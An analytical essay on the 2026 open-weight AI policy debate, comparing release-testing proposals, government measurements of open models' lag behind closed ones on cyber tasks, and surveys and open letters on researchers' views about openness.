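Few people in this debate want to ban open weights altogether. Some want to stop the release of particular models, and others want to make release depend on a test. A third group would ban models by country of origin. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, reports suggested that US officials were considering whether to forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would restrict use rather than release, and would apply regardless of a model's capabilities.

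Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, opposed a ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to carry out an attack are not legitimate American businesses.

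Amodei asked for three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety testing before release.

The first two concern his main worry, that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He said that whether anyone published the weights was irrelevant to this worry. Only the testing deals directly with open release. It would cover cyberattacks, biology and whether a model has dangerous aims of its own, and would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

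Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risks of a highly capable model, including what people could do with it after fine-tuning, before deciding whether to publish it. They expect some models to be too risky to publish at first.

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a tiered system in which developers would publish a model openly only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Government safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set thresholds and testing methods for specific threats. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could present their evidence as a "safety case", a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence.

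They suggest letting verified researchers download the weights of models that are above the threshold but would still be useful to science, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which the weights can't be downloaded. They also admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any of the tiers, which would leave most of the world without them.

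The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the most detailed instructions. Developers should attack their own model before release, by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes and measuring what it can then do, and give auditors full access to the weights. They should then weigh four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

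| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if people alter the model | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Releases the model in stages or to approved users, or offers it as a service while deciding about the weights |
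| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspends or postpones release |

A capability that would be acceptable in a closed model can put an open one in a higher zone, because more people can reach it and nobody can control how they use it. Amodei's proposal differs somewhat in that he would test open and closed models alike and use the results to judge whether openness adds risk. But if testers leave a closed model's safeguards on and remove an open model's, the open one will look more dangerous even when the two are equally capable. That seems a fair comparison if the aim is to find out what an attacker could do with each.

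Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a leading open-weight developer can delay a release and still complete it. Because Z.ai chose the tests and made the release decision itself, the example does not establish that the tests were strict enough.

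A condition on open release can amount to a ban in practice. If a rule requires developers to show that safeguards will survive tampering, and nobody knows how to build them, no model with dangerous capabilities can pass. Supporters of the rule would say this is the right result until the research improves. An opponent who accepted the condition because it sounded moderate might feel misled.

### What the advocates of restriction concede

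All these proposals accept that openness has real benefits. Seger and colleagues recognise three: outsiders can evaluate models, beneficial research moves faster, and control over AI is less concentrated. They think other measures, such as structured access for auditors and a greater public say in decisions about AI, could provide much of each benefit, though they admit that these measures have shortcomings. Anthropic grants that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. Amodei rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

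Özcan and colleagues accept the economic benefits but found few studies that measure them for open-weight models. The figures they offer come from related fields, including an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. They also warn against treating open models as one group. Among the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, the largest had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest.

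Concordia AI and Z.ai concede the most to supporters of open release. Their framework applies only to models near the frontier, and cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh its additional risks. It also leaves out the risk of humans losing control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. People who consider that risk the most serious will probably disagree, since anyone with the weights could run a model without safeguards and its developer could not switch it off. But that argument is about what could happen, and Concordia AI and Z.ai are right that nobody has yet documented such an effect.

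### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are close behind closed ones, a developer that keeps a dangerous capability to itself delays the public's access only briefly. One way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first reached the best open model's score on a given test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how far open models trail the most capable ones using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months, but the two averages cover different models, so the one-month difference probably means little. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning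 about photographs of furniture assembly.

AISI reported in July 2026 that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyberattacks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder, AISI used two kinds of test. On a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in software, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

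AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios, and the simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack. AISI also did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. That estimate comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened.

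A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench, one of the tests given to Kimi K3, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, better than any earlier open model, but the leading American models averaged 76.2%. According to The Decoder, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

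The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests to compare what the models could do. An actual attacker would face those safeguards in the public versions but hardly any in Kimi K3. The difference in what attackers can get from open and closed models may therefore be much smaller than the difference in scores.

The most capable models have also improved again. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on the easier network in July, never succeeded.

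### Why the same gap supports both sides

Suppose a closed model gains the ability to break into well-defended networks in January, and open models are six months behind. If the developer keeps the weights private, nobody can download a similar model until about July, and defenders can use the closed model in the meantime to find and fix flaws in their own systems. On this view, AISI's finding that the gap between closed and open models has narrowed is bad news, because defenders have less time to prepare.

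A supporter of openness can conclude from the same six months that restriction achieves little, because attackers get the capability in July anyway. Until then, researchers and small companies go without the model, and some may move to a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

Which view is better depends on how quickly defenders can act. Six months is a long time for a company that can update its software in a week, but not for a waterworks whose equipment hasn't been updated in years. Biological defence takes longer still, and Anthropic says defending against a new pandemic virus would take several years at best. A short delay is therefore least useful against a biological attack, the danger that most worries advocates of restriction. To prevent one, a restriction would also have to cover later open models, wherever their developers were. Amodei accepts this, and writes that testing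 would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

The measured gap also does not show what a different policy would achieve. It exists partly because the leading developers keep their weights private, and it would vanish if they published everything. It would probably grow if every open-weight developer had to pass a demanding test. Developers can also catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on a closed model's answers. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though his company has a commercial interest in stopping it.

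### Who gains from each policy

The main charge against Anthropic in July 2026 was that it had a commercial interest in restricting open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and had never released an open one. When Nvidia's chief executive led an industry letter against restrictions on open weights, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that closed developers stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. It also reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep out competitors.

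Amodei denied supporting a ban on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). He reasonably argued in his post that the ban would have protected American companies from competition. But critics then turned to the measures he did support. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company, in the rest of its title, of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argued that chip controls, mandatory testing and action against distillation all favour whoever already owns the computing power.

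This description of the effects seems largely right. Testing costs burden a small company more than a large one, and the exemption for less capable models would not help a small company that built a capable one. Ending distillation would remove a cheap way to catch up with Anthropic. None of this proves that Amodei is insincere. Seger and colleagues made a similar argument three years earlier, and most of them worked at universities and research institutes that sell no models.

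Companies that favour openness also have commercial interests. The Hindustan Times noted that Nvidia has a wider market when many small developers need chips than when only a handful of closed laboratories do. Cloud companies can also gain, because most users have to rent machines large enough for the biggest open models, though some of these companies sell access to closed models too. Meta's open Llama models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. Meta has since become less consistently open, and Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through a service.

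OpenAI's interests are mixed. It earns most of its money from closed models and has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling them in breach of its terms. Yet it signed a letter that describes distillation as ordinary practice. OpenAI and Google signed only after people had noticed their absence.

Both sides stand to gain, so a company's position is weak evidence of whether its argument is sound, and even weaker evidence of what its researchers think. Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible and thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies. It added that restrictions would not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities.

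## What researchers answer when surveys ask about openness

In three known surveys, AI researchers or related experts were asked directly about sharing models. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed researchers who had papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*) surveyed a small group of experts for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They asked about "AGI labs", meaning companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). They also counted Microsoft and Meta. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) describe a much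 larger survey that their team at University College London (UCL) ran in summer 2024.

| Survey | Dates | People invited | Answers | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 September to 13 October 2019 | 3,030 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (17%) | "What is your view toward publicly sharing the following aspects of research", with "trained model" as one of seven aspects | 22% said "it must be shared every time"; 84% said so of a high-level description of methods |
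| Zhang and colleagues | As above | As above | As above | "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review" | 59% agreed |
| Schuett and colleagues | 26 April to 8 May 2023 | 92 hand-picked experts | 51 (55%) | "AGI labs should not open-source powerful models", with the exception "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe to do so" | Average of 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2; 13.7% disagreed |
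| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv | 4,260 analysed (4.3%) | "Advanced AI models should be open-source" | Most agreed |

Differences in the wording of the questions may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. Only about a fifth of researchers surveyed in 2019 insisted on sharing trained models, while most researchers surveyed in 2024 wanted advanced models to be open-source, and experts surveyed in 2023 wanted companies to prove safety first.

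Other recent surveys asked about different topics. O'Donovan and colleagues review four that they say covered forecasts, the balance of risks and benefits, and regulation: a forecasting survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, and surveys of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, and 1,013 experts by the Pew Research Center. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 asks directly about open release, though one may exist.

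### What the 22% chose

Zhang and colleagues showed each respondent some of the things a researcher might make public, such as code, training data or a trained model. For each one the respondent picked a level:

- 5: "It must be shared every time."
- 4: Researchers need "a very strong reason not to share".
- 3: Researchers "are encouraged to share".
- 2: Sharing is preferable but not paramount.
- 1: The choice is completely up to the researchers.
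- 0: It doesn't matter.

The 22% are the respondents who picked level 5 for the trained model. No level on the scale expresses opposition to sharing, so the other 78% cannot be counted as opponents. Level 4 is almost as demanding as level 5, and levels 2 and 3 also favour sharing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that respondents wanted researchers to feel encouraged, but not obliged, to share code, training data and trained models.

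The words "every time" rule out even rare exceptions. Suppose a researcher thinks that developers should publish their models, except for the rare ones that could help make a weapon. She can't choose level 5, so she will probably choose level 4, since a weapon is a very strong reason not to share. A colleague who would publish everything except models trained on patients' records would probably do the same, and both would count among the 78%.

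This scale has no answer for someone who thinks developers should normally keep their models private. The nearest answers are levels 1 and 0, which people with no strong view will also choose. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many researchers opposed sharing trained models in 2019, but it does show that few researchers considered sharing them a duty without exceptions.

Fear of misuse may not be the reason that support for sharing trained models is so much lower than support for sharing methods. A high-level description of methods takes little effort to write and is a basic part of a paper, whereas a trained model may be large, awkward to host or valuable to an employer. The survey did not ask for reasons, so its results cannot separate these practical considerations from concern about harm.

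The figure for trained models also rests on fewer people than the headline number suggests. Each respondent rated three of the seven aspects, picked at random, so on average three-sevenths of them rated any one aspect:

524 × 3/7 ≈ 225

For a result of 22% from 225 people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 225) ≈ 0.054,

or about five percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 17% to 27%. The real number of raters was probably lower, because the 524 include people who finished only part of the questionnaire. An earlier question about governance challenges drew answers from 430. If as many reached the question about sharing, about 184 of them rated the trained model, and the margin is six points. This is precise enough for the contrast with 84%, though not for small differences between groups.

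### Who answered in 2019

Zhang and colleagues partly checked whether respondents were typical by looking up public information on 446 randomly chosen non-respondents. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be studying for a doctorate (33% against 20%), and they scored lower on a common measure of publications and citations. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias overall. Still, the answers lean towards junior academics, and the non-respondents' views on sharing are unknown.

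Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on how openly people should share research. The two groups may well agree, but on the question about the trained model, the survey could reliably detect only a large difference. About 35% of respondents worked in industry, some of them alongside a university post, so at most about 79 of the 225 people who rated the trained model were from industry. If 22% is roughly right for everyone, a comparison of those 79 with the remaining 146 would miss a true gap of ten percentage points more often than not.

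Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sample may also underrepresent industry researchers who work on products, because they publish less often at these conferences.

### Review before publication

The question about pre-publication review was much more specific. Zhang and colleagues defined it as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publication for work with some chance of adverse impacts. The lead and senior authors had to take part, and the discussion had to last at least an hour and be able to change a decision, for example by leading the authors to leave parts of the work unpublished. Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents to consider the time this would take researchers. Overall, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, and support was higher among people familiar with AI safety research.

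Researchers can support review before publication and still strongly prefer openness, because a review can end in full publication and the definition covers only work with some chance of harm. But at least some of those who favoured sharing in general must have accepted that a serious discussion might come first and might occasionally stop a release.

The order of the questions may have slightly affected the answers. Respondents answered questions about AI safety, autonomous weapons and Google's military work, then the question about review, and immediately after it the question about sharing. Someone who has just read about the harm research can do may hesitate to say that researchers must share a model "every time". Everyone saw the same order, so the survey cannot show how large any effect was.

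The survey's date also matters, because it ran while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Respondents who had followed the dispute had a vivid example of a trained model that its developer thought too risky to share. Those who thought of their own work probably pictured smaller, more specialised models.

### The UCL survey and its undefined term

The UCL team surveyed a much broader group. It collected articles posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. These articles had 165,226 different authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They included people who build AI systems, scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The questionnaire was available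 only in English, and of the respondents who named a country, 25% worked in the United States and 8% in China.

O’Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%. That figure matches the number of people who started the survey:

| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

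The published results come from about one in 23 of the people invited. With 4,260 answers, the random error is at most about 1.5 percentage points, so self-selection is the greater danger. Low response rates are normal for this method, and Bao and colleagues reached 8% with a similar one. The UCL team expects some self-selection and warns against reading too much into the results. According to Tech Brew (2025), the team also called for more research into the opinions of a wider community of AI researchers.

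The team asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and reports that most wanted models to be open source. It deliberately left "open-source" undefined because the term's meaning is contested, and cautions that the answers depend on how each person understood it.

The disagreement over the term is large enough to affect the result. People often call Meta's Llama models open source, for example, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes them as open-weight. Among UCL respondents who agreed with the statement, anyone who used the term loosely may have been endorsing what Meta already did, while anyone who used it strictly was asking Meta, as well as OpenAI, to publish much more.

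A third respondent may have taken the term to mean a legal status. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, models with an open-source licence may be exempt from some reporting and oversight rules. Someone who favours downloadable models but wants their developers to report to a regulator could hesitate over the same statement.

"Should" is also ambiguous. It can express a hope that somebody will build good open models, a norm for every developer, or a demand for legislation. "Advanced" could mean the best model in the world or any model more capable than last year's.

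Some of the other answers make it unlikely that the majority wanted openness without conditions. Two-thirds of respondents thought that the makers of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' impacts. If more than half wanted open-source models, at least a sixth of respondents must have held both views. Developers have little control over a model's impacts once they publish its weights, so these respondents may want something stricter than current open release. Or they may think that developers can be responsible for impacts they cannot control.

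Support for openness about models did not extend to unrestricted use of training data either. Only one in four respondents would let companies train on any publicly available text or images, and 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators. Requiring permission would not rule out open models, but it could make the training data harder to publish, since permission to train on a book does not necessarily include permission to distribute it.

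A majority also thought the technology industry had too large a role in setting research priorities, a result O'Donovan and colleagues present alongside the one on open source. Many respondents may have taken "open-source" mainly to mean less control by a few companies, with little thought of weapons or hacking. The survey included no question about this, and openness was a small part of it. The summary of the team's full report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists thirteen insights, none about open-source models.

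### Whether most academics agreed

"Most" describes all respondents, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. The overall majority alone does not show that most academics wanted advanced models to be open-source.

Let A be the share of all respondents who agreed and U the share of university and research staff who did. In the least favourable case for a majority among academics, every one of the other 23% agreed. Then

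U = (A − 0.23) / 0.77.

Overall agreement must exceed 61.5% to guarantee that a majority of academics agreed, because the other 23% of respondents could all have agreed (0.23 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.615). If overall agreement was 55%, which would still count as "most", only about 42% of academics might have agreed.

The same calculation gives a much higher threshold for the remaining 23%, who worked in industry, government or the public sector. Academics alone could account for 77 percentage points of overall agreement, so a majority of the others is certain to agree only if overall agreement exceeds 88.5% (0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23).

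These are worst cases, and real groups rarely differ so much. Academics and industry researchers differed only slightly on training data, so a huge gap between them on open source seems unlikely. Most academics in the sample probably agreed. The inference is weaker for industry researchers, who could have been evenly divided or mildly opposed without changing the total much.

### Fifty-one experts and a condition

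The Centre for the Governance of AI wanted to identify good practices for companies building very capable AI, not to find out what ordinary researchers thought, so it chose people with knowledge of safety and governance. The team first picked sectors, then organisations, then individuals within them, and finally added some experts from elsewhere. It considered people's publications and job roles, and whether they were likely to be available and willing to take part.

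Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. Twenty-five named an AGI lab as their sector, 13 academia and 13 civil society, though respondents could name more than one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was subjective and probably favoured experts they already knew. *New Survey*, a blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, names the 33 participants who gave permission. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Hugging Face, and none listed Meta or EleutherAI as an affiliation. Noemi Dreksler, who worked on this survey and the one from 2019, also co-wrote the paper by Seger and colleagues that argues for holding back some models.

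The survey had a high response rate and is a reasonable guide to what a particular circle of specialists thought in 2023. But few of the named participants publish open models, and the survey's percentages are not estimates for AI researchers in general.

Participants rated fifty statements from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). The statement on open-sourcing averaged 1.3, a little above "somewhat agree". Seven people (13.7%) disagreed with it. That share is small, but it is three times the average for all fifty statements and places this one among the five with the most disagreement.

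Judging from the other results, a clear majority supported the condition, between about 61% and 86.3%. The upper limit follows from the 13.7% who disagreed. For the lower limit, Schuett and colleagues list the statements that drew the most "I don't know" and "neither agree nor disagree" answers, and this one is on neither list. At most 13.7% can therefore have answered "I don't know" and at most 11.8% "neither agree nor disagree", which leaves at least about 61% who agreed.

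It is less clear what they supported. The statement puts the burden of proof on the company, much as MIRI would. But people could agree with it and expect nearly all models to be published, because they think most are easy to show safe, or almost none, because they think safety is almost impossible to demonstrate. The terms "powerful" and "sufficiently safe" are vague enough to allow either view. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because one of the seven might want companies to publish powerful models without such proof, while another might want them never to publish.

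Schuett and colleagues suspect that support for this and other specific ways of releasing models was lower because the statements were too general. Staged deployment also averaged 1.3. A statement that labs should strongly consider offering powerful models only through an interface averaged 1.2, though it was worded more softly than the rest. The experts agreed much more strongly that labs should assess a model's risks before deployment, which averaged 1.9, than they did on how labs should then release it.

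The survey found no statistically significant differences between sectors on any single statement, but with groups of 25, 13 and 13, only very large differences would have reached significance.

### The YouCongress poll

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites what it calls a poll of AI experts, from the website YouCongress. The experts were split on whether to "ban future open-source AI models" that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

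YouCongress is a voting site rather than an ordinary survey. Its users vote on policy questions or delegate their votes to others, including public figures. The site takes public figures' positions from quotations, which an AI system now finds and people check. It also used AI-generated "digital twins" of well-known people to fill in opinions, until it removed them in September 2025. Björkegren cites the poll as a 2025 source, so the version he consulted may have contained these invented answers.

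Collecting quotations, even genuine ones, involves neither drawing a sample of researchers nor asking them the question. Whoever compiles the quotations has to decide what a remark made for another purpose implies about this particular ban. For example, Björkegren quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expects it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI is unwise. Sutskever is plainly criticising open release, but he could think it unwise without wanting governments to forbid it. Researchers who often speak in public are also far more likely to be quoted than those who do not.

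A collection of sourced quotations is useful for learning what prominent people have said. But the proportions on each side depend mostly on whom the site includes, so "split" is not evidence of overall expert opinion.

### Can the answers fit together?

One person could easily have given the most common type of answer in all three surveys. Consider three researchers with different views:

| View | Trained model (2019) | Companies must show safety first (2023) | "Open-source" (2024) |
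|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every model | Level 5 | Disagree | Agree |
| Publish unless the model is dangerous | Level 4 | Agree | Probably agree |
| Publish ordinary models but keep the most capable ones closed | Level 3 or 4 | Agree | Disagree |

The researcher in the middle row falls outside the 22%, backs the condition on powerful models, and joins the UCL majority, all without changing her mind. In 2019 she would have had to accept a rule without exceptions. In 2023 the statement included the exception, and in 2024 the statement was general, so she supplied the exception herself. If many researchers think as she does, we would expect all three results.

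But the surveys don't show that they do, because they covered different people in different years. The specialists surveyed in 2023 were probably more worried about misuse than the typical author of a machine learning paper. About half of them worked at the kind of company the statement was about, and several of those companies sell access to closed models. If the UCL team had put the 2023 statement to its own respondents, support might have been much lower.

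Two surveys asked similar questions and got very different results. Schuett and colleagues asked whether AGI labs should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it, and 98% agreed. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% backed pre-publication review. Schuett and colleagues' question didn't specify how much work the review would involve and applied only to a few large companies. Zhang and colleagues' question specified an hour's discussion with senior authors, reminded respondents of the burden, and also applied to universities, where many of them worked. Differences in wording, in the people asked and in the four years between the surveys could all have contributed to the 39-point gap, but the data don't show how much each one did.

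People tend to agree with whatever a statement proposes, which makes the comparison harder still. The UCL statement favoured openness and the 2023 statement favoured a restriction. This tendency would have inflated both majorities, so each may overstate how firmly people held the view.

Surveyors could find out at little cost how much of the apparent disagreement comes from the wording. They could split one sample at random, ask half whether advanced models should be open-source, and ask the other half the same question with the condition about safety attached. With as many respondents as UCL had, each half would contain 2,130 people, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points. A further question could define "open-source" as downloadable weights and name a specific model. The results would still leave out people who ignore the invitation.

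### What has changed since each survey

Zhang and colleagues did their survey before GPT-3 existed. The experts surveyed in 2023 answered about two months after the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked. As Björkegren recounts, Meta had meant to give the weights only to approved researchers and officials, and at first tried to have the copies taken down. It published Llama 2 for anyone to download in July, after the survey closed. So for these experts, "open-sourcing" a powerful model was still largely a question about what companies might do next.

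The UCL survey, the most recent, closed on 22 July 2024. Eight days later, Fortune (2024) covered the US Commerce Department's first report on open models, in which the department saw no need to restrict them for the time being. The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI that October, so no UCL respondent could have had the final version in mind.

The models changed more than the policy did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI followed with gpt-oss in August. By 2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones. The government tests of Kimi K3, the Hugging Face break-in and reports of a possible US ban on using Chinese open-weight models all came in July of that year.

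These events could have moved opinion in either direction. A researcher who agreed with the UCL statement in 2024 may since have decided that an "advanced" model is now too dangerous to publish. Another may have concluded from the Hugging Face incident that defenders need open models more than before, or that restrictions are pointless when Chinese developers will publish anyway. A third may have come to depend on open-weight models for her work over the past two years. None of the three surveys followed the same people over time, which Zhang and colleagues had recommended for future studies.

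## What letters, consultations and working practice show

Evidence about support for openness also comes from open letters, a US government consultation and what researchers do in their own work. Some of it is more recent than any of the surveys. But nobody collected it to measure opinion, so what each source shows depends on who could take part, who did, and what exactly they supported.

### The 2023 Joint Statement

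The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, dates from late 2023 and has 1,821 signatures. Signers did not have to be AI researchers, and they describe themselves as scientists, policymakers, engineers, activists, entrepreneurs, educators and journalists. Mozilla shows 82 of the names before a link to the rest. Those 82 include Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, both then at Meta, three people from the French developer Mistral, and ministers from France and Taiwan. About 20 of the 82 gave a university or public research institute as their affiliation, and a few of those worked at business schools. Mozilla probably put well-known people first, so the other 1,739 may be a different mix.

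Even if all 1,821 signers had been AI researchers, they would have been a small part of the field. The UCL team found 165,226 people who had written AI papers, and the number of signers is 1.1% of that total.

The signers called for investment in openness, from open source to open science, so that outsiders could study AI, hold its developers to account and enter the market. They rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society. They did not ask anyone to publish a particular model's weights or oppose safety tests before release. Someone who wanted to limit the weights of dangerous models to approved researchers could have signed without contradiction.

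The signers also said they had "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". They included Stefano Maffulli, of the Open Source Initiative, and Bruce Schneier, who a year later attacked the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The statement is good evidence that many prominent people disliked the prospect of a few companies controlling AI, but weak evidence of how many wanted frontier weights to be public.

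### The NTIA's 332 comments

NTIA's notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened the consultation on open weights in February 2024 and invited written comments until 27 March. It followed an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. The order defined a "dual-use" model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well, perhaps after some modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The subject was therefore narrower than Mozilla's, and commenters had more reason than Mozilla's signers to think about dangerous models.

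The agency received 332 comments. The only known count of the views in them comes from Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a newsletter post whose author favours open models and had submitted a comment himself. He gave the full text to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and, in smaller portions, to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Both models estimated that about 80% of the comments were broadly in favour of open-source AI. He had no time to check this by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70%. A clear majority probably favoured open models, even if the chatbots made many mistakes.

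It is less clear what that majority wanted. According to Hyperdimensional, many of the supporters thought that frontier models should start out closed, and that those models or similar ones should become open later. Seger and colleagues, who argue for restriction, say something very similar about the most capable models, so a count of "for" and "against" would separate people who largely agree. Other comments hardly fit either label. The Open Source Initiative reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the agency to consider the advantages and disadvantages across the whole range of openness, while a software industry association recommended a risk-based approach.

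Nearly all the organisations that wanted bans or severe restrictions were non-profit groups concerned with AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions. The comments give some evidence of the views of organisations with the time and staff to answer a government notice, but each comment counted once, whether it came from one person or the US Chamber of Commerce.

Some academics signed a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, in March 2024. *Mozilla Pushes Feds to Embrace Truly Open, Transparent AI Models*, a PC Mag article reposted by APH Networks, describes the senders as nearly 50 non-profit organisations, AI firms and academic researchers. They included EleutherAI and the Computing Research Association, whose members include many university computer science departments. Mozilla (2024) reported that the letter urged the White House and Congress to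 use "great caution" when deciding whether and how to regulate the publication of open models. Because the request was about law, a signer could support it and still think that some developers should keep their weights private.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed in July, relied heavily on the comments but did not treat them as votes. The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted "at this time" and watch for new risks, partly by measuring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. If the evidence changed, the government could restrict access to some models.

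NTIA also conceded that evidence for a restriction might come too late unless research and monitoring improved, as critics such as MIRI had argued.

### From 25 signatures to more than 270

The largest recent show of support for open release is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers published on 24 July with 25 signatories. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

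IT-Online's list of signatories had 77 names by 27 July, including OpenAI and Google. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 on 2 August, including Amazon. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft, but Anthropic had not.

OpenAI changed its position within three days. It may have agreed with the letter from the start and needed time to approve it, or it may have wanted to avoid criticism. The signature settled little about OpenAI's views on regulation, since the article in IT-Online describes it as lobbying for more restrictions and then names it as a signatory.

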